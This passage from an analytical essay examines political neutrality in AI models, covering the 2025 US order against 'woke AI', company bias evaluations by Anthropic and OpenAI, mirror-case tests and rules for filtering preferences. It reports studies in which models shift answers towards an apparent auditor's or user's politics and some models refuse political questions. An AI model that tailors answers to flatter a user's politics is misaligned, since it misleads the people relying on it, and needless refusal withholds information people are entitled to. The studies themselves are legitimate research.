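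Kazeev and Phan are more willing to accept laws that require silence than laws that require lying. Under the European Union's right to be forgotten, people can have certain search results about themselves removed. Kazeev and Phan expect AI companies to obey such laws, but want them to interpret the laws narrowly and tell users about the effect. By the same reasoning, a conservative government could stop a model from giving information about homosexuality, and a progressive one could stop it from quoting scripture against homosexuality, though neither could make the model lie.

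A floor of this kind still has practical advantages, because outsiders can check a statistic or a forecast more easily than they can check whether an answer was harmful. Kazeev and Phan also want developers to publish each version of the floor and let people challenge it. However, they say that models should keep safety limits on lawful but harmful output, and don't say what those limits should be. A developer who adopted their proposal would still have to decide which harms count, as would a developer who adopted Hagendorff's.

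### The US order against "woke AI"

The US government has tried to influence these choices as a customer. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Truth-seeking models prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, according to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Prevents Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). Neutrality means that developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, according to AGORA's summary, *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). The order makes allowances for technical limits and national security systems.

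The Office of Management and Budget issued the detailed guidance on 11 December 2025 in a memorandum from its director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It directs companies seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts to measure their model's political bias*. Agencies must write the two principles into their contracts and may cancel a contract if the company doesn't comply, as Fiddler AI's *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI* explains. Digital Policy Alert lists the guidance as in force from 11 March 2026 until 11 December 2027, unless the office extends it.

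Defenders of the order have some good arguments. A government needs accurate answers from the software it buys and may reasonably refuse a product that lectures its staff. The order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race of the American founders, which was wrong regardless of politics. The order also leaves other customers free to choose. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes its statement that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace". A conservative could add that the Biden administration's emphasis on equity in AI was also a political choice.

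The rule against partisan judgements would be neutral if officials applied it to both sides. But the order calls diversity, equity and inclusion "one of the most pervasive and destructive" ideologies, and its title names only the left's ideology. When he signed it, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. These examples are likely to influence what officials look for, just as a survey's choice of groups influences who seems intolerant. An official who has read the order will probably notice an answer that praises diversity programmes sooner than one that praises border walls.

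Brookings, a think tank, asks what it would mean in practice for a model to be free of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Suppose an official asks a model whether employers discriminate against black applicants. Researchers who sent employers matching CVs have often found that they do. A truth-seeking model should report this, but its developer might worry that the answer sounds like DEI. If accuracy comes first, as the fact sheet implies, the developer has no reason to worry. But if officials judge answers by which political side they seem to favour, the order would produce the distortion it is meant to prevent.

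Because the order focuses on intention, a company could train a model to avoid harm, find that it leans left, and truthfully say in its defence that it never intended the lean. If Hagendorff were right that the lean is inevitable, the government would have to accept this defence or buy no aligned models. If he is wrong, and developers can correct the lean, a company that measures it and leaves it in place has a weaker excuse.

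So far, companies have considerable freedom to decide what neutrality means. In Lawfare, an American legal publication, Hickok (2026) objects that the guidance lets them evaluate their own models and applies little scrutiny to existing contracts. This freedom makes officials less likely to impose the president's politics on every answer, but it also lets a company pass by choosing an easy test.

If a Democratic president kept both principles word for word but retitled the order "Preventing MAGA AI" and named Christian nationalism as the destructive ideology, many of the present order's supporters would rightly call it partisan. A company that wanted contracts from both presidents might have to retrain its model after the election, even though the official definition of neutrality had not changed.

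## Ways to make the line less partisan

Supporters of the US order can quickly check whether they like the rule or only its present target by imagining the order retitled "Preventing MAGA AI". A company, court or town could routinely run this kind of check. It could also exclude only the preferences that fail every test, protect rights instead of filtering preferences, require political opponents to agree on what is intolerant, or publish its decisions and hear appeals.

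### Judging a preference beside its mirror case

AI companies have turned the mirror case into an automated test. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with each pair split between opposite political sides. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded every model's answers, including its own, on whether both sides got similar depth, effort and evidence.

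Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94. Anthropic treats these four as roughly equal. GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 scored 66. The models mentioned opposing views much less often. Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46 per cent. Refusals ranged from almost none for Grok 4 to 9 per cent for Llama 4.

Anthropic had a reason to want good results, since it published them while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). It checked Claude's grading against GPT-5's, and the two agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85 per cent of the time. But two models can agree because they share a bias, and they can also interpret the question differently. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring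 political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

The score also doesn't show which side got the better answer. A model that fails 5 per cent of the pairs fails about 68, and it could favour the left in all 68 or in half. Later models have scored about the same. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 for Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 5 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6, according to Anthropic's system card, though Sonnet 5 mentions opposing views nearly twice as often. With scores this high, the test can no longer show much improvement.

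OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five faults: dismissing the user's view, inflaming it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107 at worst, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT answers show political bias. But most answers aren't about politics. If one in a hundred is political, almost 1 per cent of the political answers could be biased.

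Emotional liberal questions distorted the answers more than emotional conservative ones. This could be a fault in the models, but it could also be because the questions are not exact counterparts. In OpenAI's example about the Mexican border, the liberal attacks a policy, asking why the country pays for something she calls racist, while the conservative proposes one, asking why the country doesn't send in the army.

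A model can also treat both sides alike when it writes essays but favour one when it has to choose. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study that told models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 midterms. GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats in 97 per cent of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans in 92 per cent. The researchers used the developer interface. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to choose, and OpenAI replied that most people use the consumer versions.

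The answer may also depend on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models changed their answers much more for a questioner who seemed right-wing than for one who seemed left-wing. CITP Blog's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports preliminary results from 160 Americans who asked about the midterms in their own ChatGPT accounts. When ChatGPT could use its memory of earlier conversations, its answers moved slightly towards the user's own party. A test that sends both prompts in a pair from a blank account would miss this effect of memory.

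### When the two cases are not alike

Equal treatment is right only if the two cases deserve the same answer. A model shouldn't offer equally strong evidence that vaccines cause autism and that they don't. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares how models write about opposed subjects such as Obama and Reagan, or socialism and capitalism. If one has a worse record, a model that praises both equally describes at least one of them inaccurately.

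A person who condemned Israel's judicial reform but excused Mexico's should have to explain why, and so should a person who did the reverse. But judging both reforms the same way could also be wrong, because Mexico set out to replace every judge and Israel did not.

*Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) suggests testing whether a judgement depends on the facts of a case or on the names in it. Researchers would describe invented groups, such as the Orins and the Belans, by size, income and level of risk, and then see whether a model's judgement changes when they substitute familiar names. People could test themselves in the same way. They might consider an unnamed community of 1,350 people whose government denies the vote to the children of women who marry outsiders, and another of several million whose government bars some employees from wearing religious symbols. Someone whose verdict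 changes on learning that these are Santa Clara and Quebec is responding to the names or to history. History may matter if, for example, outsiders long controlled a people. In that case the description should include it, and it should count equally for any other group with the same history.

*Poli-Bias* (2026) tried a version of this with real countries, giving models pairs of legally equivalent scenarios in which only the countries differed. One Qwen model rejected the premise for just one of the two countries in 22.3 per cent of pairs, and another did so in 14.2 per cent. No other model did so in more than 2.8 per cent. Some of these rejections may be reasonable, since one country may never have done what the scenario describes.

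Mirror cases test only for consistency. A town that silenced both its mosque and its evangelical preacher would pass, and so would a town that silenced neither.

### Neutrality as a matter of degree

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no model could be fully neutral, however well its developers tested it. The idea of neutrality already favours values such as tolerance and civility. The middle of the political spectrum is also a position, and doing nothing helps whichever side is stronger. Nobody can fully check for neutrality either, because the consequences of an answer are uncertain and a developer's intentions are hidden. Training data and human raters also add biases.

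*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), from Chalmers University of Technology, reports a study of about 148,000 AI-written texts on 107 Swedish political issues. Most models were near the centre of Swedish politics, and only Grok clearly stood apart. That is reassuring for Swedes who fear that chatbots support one party, but those who think the centre is wrong about migration can still object.

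Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", and propose eight ways to approximate it.

| Level | Technique | What it involves | A drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | Refusal | Declining to answer | May keep people from learning their rights |
| One answer | Avoidance | Giving related facts without answering | A bare fact can sound like an endorsement |
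| One answer | Reasonable pluralism | Presenting all reasonable views | Someone must decide which are reasonable |
| One answer | Output transparency | Labelling a slanted answer as slanted | The slant can still persuade |
| One system | Uniform neutrality | Answering all users alike | Ignores what a particular user needs |
| One system | Reflective neutrality | Adopting each user's own slant | Reinforces what users already think |
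| One system | System transparency | Documenting the model's slants | Doesn't remove them |
| All systems | Neutrality through diversity | Offering models with different slants | Some may spread misinformation |

Some of these techniques conflict, since a model can't give everyone the same answer and also adopt each user's slant. Fisher and colleagues would choose between techniques according to the question. If a teacher in Quebec asks whether she may wear a headscarf at work, she needs to know the law. If she asks whether the law is just, the model can present several views, but its developer then has to decide which views are reasonable, as Rawls and Quong had to. A Belgian who asks for a leaflet like Daniel Féret's doesn't want a range of views, so the model must either write the leaflet or refuse.

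### Excluding only what fails every test

A cautious filter would exclude a preference only if it failed all five tests. This would be hard to abuse, because a partisan official would have to stretch five different standards to exclude the same preference.

It would exclude the wish to expel Williams's minority out of prejudice. That wish is about other people, denies them a right, asks for terms they could not accept as equals and comes from hostility. The expelled minority also couldn't vote to come back. But suppose the 900 want the minority's houses. Their wish is now personal and need not be hostile, so it passes the content and motive tests. It therefore counts, and the expulsion goes ahead because the gains still exceed the losses.

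The filter would exclude very little in the disputes over real laws. It would count every vote on the call to prayer, because opponents of the ban would remain free to reverse it. The ban would therefore pass by 55 to 45. The filter would also count the wish to keep Santa Clara's membership rule, which probably passes the motive test.

Requiring all five tests to agree before excluding a preference can let many harmful preferences through. Suppose, for illustration, that each test flags 80 per cent of the preferences that deserve exclusion and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others, and that the tests make their mistakes independently. Requiring all five to agree would wrongly exclude only about 3 harmless preferences in 10,000, but it would catch just 33 per cent of the harmful ones. Requiring any three to agree would catch 94 per cent of the harmful preferences and wrongly exclude 6 per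 cent of the harmless ones. Real tests would do worse because their mistakes overlap. For example, the content and motive tests often pick out the same people.

Requiring only three failures also makes the line partisan again. Santa Clara's rule fails the reciprocity and effects tests, so the result depends on whether women's equality matters more than the tribe's right to define its membership. Bill 21 could fail the rights, reciprocity and motive tests or pass all three, depending on who applies them.

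### Counting everything and forbidding some results

Constitutional rights let people want whatever they like but forbid certain outcomes. Officials don't have to study anyone's motives, and people on opposing sides can use the same protection. The rule that protected Frank Collin's right to march in Skokie also protects a civil rights march through a hostile town.

When a list of rights sets the line, people argue about the list instead. Fisher and colleagues thought that models need not be neutral about the rights in the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and tested whether models would answer questions about them directly. GPT-4o answered directly 64.6 per cent of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8 per cent of its answers, as if the rights were open questions. The researchers counted this as a mistake, but the Declaration doesn't settle the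 disputes over hate speech. Collin could cite article 19, which protects freedom of expression, and the Belgian prosecutors could cite article 7, which promises protection against incitement to discrimination. Kazeev and Phan's minimum standard for AI models has a similar difficulty, because developers must still decide which harms it covers.

The protection also depends on who can change the list. Swiss voters put the ban on minarets into the constitution, and the population cap would have gone there too. Quebec could override religious freedom but not the right to vote. If a bare majority can amend the list, it protects a minority only until the majority cares enough to change it. If nobody can amend it, the protections last, but so do any mistakes, including leaving out rights that later generations consider basic.

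A list of rights also doesn't stop prejudice from influencing any decision the list doesn't cover, which is why Goodin wanted input filters as well.

### Requiring political opponents to agree

A company could require a majority of the liberals and a majority of the conservatives on its panel to agree before it calls a post hateful. Under a simple majority of the whole panel, whether the company kept the post that 65 per cent of liberals and 35 per cent of conservatives would call hateful depended on whom it hired. Under the two-majority rule, it keeps that post whatever the panel's mix of liberals and conservatives. Group-aware consensus applies a similar idea to choosing statements.

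People sometimes agree on such judgements even against their own side's interest. Harrison (2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats thought that leading models leaned left on contentious topics. Democrats have no obvious partisan reason to think so, which makes their judgement more convincing than a complaint from Republicans alone. AI companies have also sought advice from people with opposing politics, though the companies still make the decisions. OpenAI says it held feedback sessions with civil society groups across the political spectrum, and Anthropic is working with three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation, on a review of how its models handle free expression.

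If opponents had to agree, each side would have a veto, and the result of a deadlock would depend on the default. If a preference counts until both sides agree to exclude it, the people who hold a prejudice can protect it by refusing. Panels in Skokie and Brussels might never have agreed that a call to send immigrants home was hateful. Féret would then have kept his right to stand for election, but his couscous poster might also have stayed up. Under the opposite default, where a preference is excluded until both sides admit it, either side can silence the other.

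Someone who is content to wait can use such a veto. In Israel, Yariv Levin could hold up the appointment of new judges without winning a vote, by refusing to convene the appointments committee. A deadline would help, after which an arbitrator both sides had chosen in advance would decide. The panel could also agree on the rule before it sees the cases, for example that a post is hateful if it describes all members of a religion as criminals. Each side could then only guess whose posts the rule would catch.

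Agreement between left and right also doesn't protect people whom both sides dislike or ignore. Secular politicians on both sides in Quebec could agree that a Muslim teacher's objection to Bill 21 was intolerant of their secular way of life. A Swiss panel would include no Syrians waiting to join their families. The panel therefore needs people the decision would affect as well as people who vote differently.

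### Publishing decisions and hearing appeals

Publishing the rules and tests at least lets outsiders see where the line is. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) released the rules for its models into the public domain, along with questions for testing whether models follow them. Anthropic released its paired requests and grader instructions. Eleven days after publishing its results, Anthropic corrected the share of Sonnet 4.5's answers that mentioned opposing views from 28 to 35 per cent.

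Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" for each model. It would break down the model's slants, for instance on economic and social questions, and describe the data and people behind them. Different countries would have separate labels. But they cite evidence that a biased model can influence even people who know about the bias.

Whoever runs a preference filter should also publish what it excluded. If Anthropic had listed the 852 statements that its moderators cut, with a reason for each, readers could have checked whether the moderators treated attacks on religion and attacks on gay people alike. The reasons also need to be specific, since unclear reasons in Féret's case left other politicians unsure what they could still propose. However, publishing the list would spread some statements that really were hateful. People could also use a published rule to work out how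 to evade it, as hostile voters in the invented town could by claiming to mind the noise.

Error rates are hard to publish because people disagree about which decisions are correct. An organisation can instead report how often a second reviewer, who doesn't know the first decision, reaches a different one. If second reviewers reversed 10 of 100 exclusions of left-wing preferences and 30 of 100 exclusions of right-wing ones, that would be a good reason to suspect the first reviewers of bias against the right, but not proof, since the second reviewers might lean right.

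An appeal does little good if it goes back to whoever made the decision, as Justice White objected in *Martinez*. Neuman wants the people affected to be able to correct how a model represents them and contest how much weight it gives them. This remedy suits AI companies and courts better than referendums, because voters in a secret ballot could not appeal when nobody knows whose preference an official has discounted.

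### Which mistake is worse

Any filter can wrongly count some preferences or wrongly exclude others, and the two mistakes harm different people.

| Preference | Who loses if officials wrongly count it | Who loses if they wrongly exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| To keep Santa Clara's membership rule | Audrey Martinez and others like her | Members who think descent through fathers keeps the tribe together |
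| To ban religious symbols at work | Teachers who believe they must cover their heads | Parents who want a secular classroom |
| To ban hate speech | Speakers whom the ban silences, and their audiences | The groups that the speech attacks |
| To cap Switzerland's population | Foreigners and their families | Voters who can't find a flat |
| To elect judges | Anyone who later needs a court to stand up to the government | Voters who had good reason to distrust the old judges |

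Wrongly counting a preference usually hurts fewer people than wrongly excluding one, but hurts them more. A Syrian may lose his family life, while each supporter of the cap loses the influence of one vote. But exclusion also does harm that is easier to overlook. A voter who loses a fair count can try again, but a filter that wrongly excludes her preference will exclude it next time too, and she can't use her vote to change that. She may also stop accepting the results, which affects everyone.

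An official who could put numbers on the two harms would have a simple rule. Let *p* be the probability that a preference deserves exclusion, *C* the harm of counting it if it does, and *E* the harm of excluding it if it does not. She should exclude it when

*p* × *C* > (1 − *p*) × *E*, or *p* > *E* / (*C* + *E*)

If wrongly counting the preference is four times as bad as wrongly excluding it, she should exclude it whenever *p* is above 20 per cent. If wrongly excluding it is four times as bad, she should exclude it only when *p* is above 80 per cent.

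If the constitution already forbids expelling a minority or taking away its vote, wrongly counting a hostile preference does less damage, so *C* falls and the official needs stronger evidence before she excludes anyone. The case for filtering is stronger where constitutional rights are weak or a majority can easily amend them, but a government that can set rights aside is also the most likely to misuse a filter.

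The numbers also depend on whose losses the official includes. In the Swiss case, if she leaves out foreigners who want to immigrate, *C* is small and almost every vote for the cap should count. If she gives them the same weight as citizens, *C* may be so large that she should exclude the vote of someone she only slightly suspects of prejudice.
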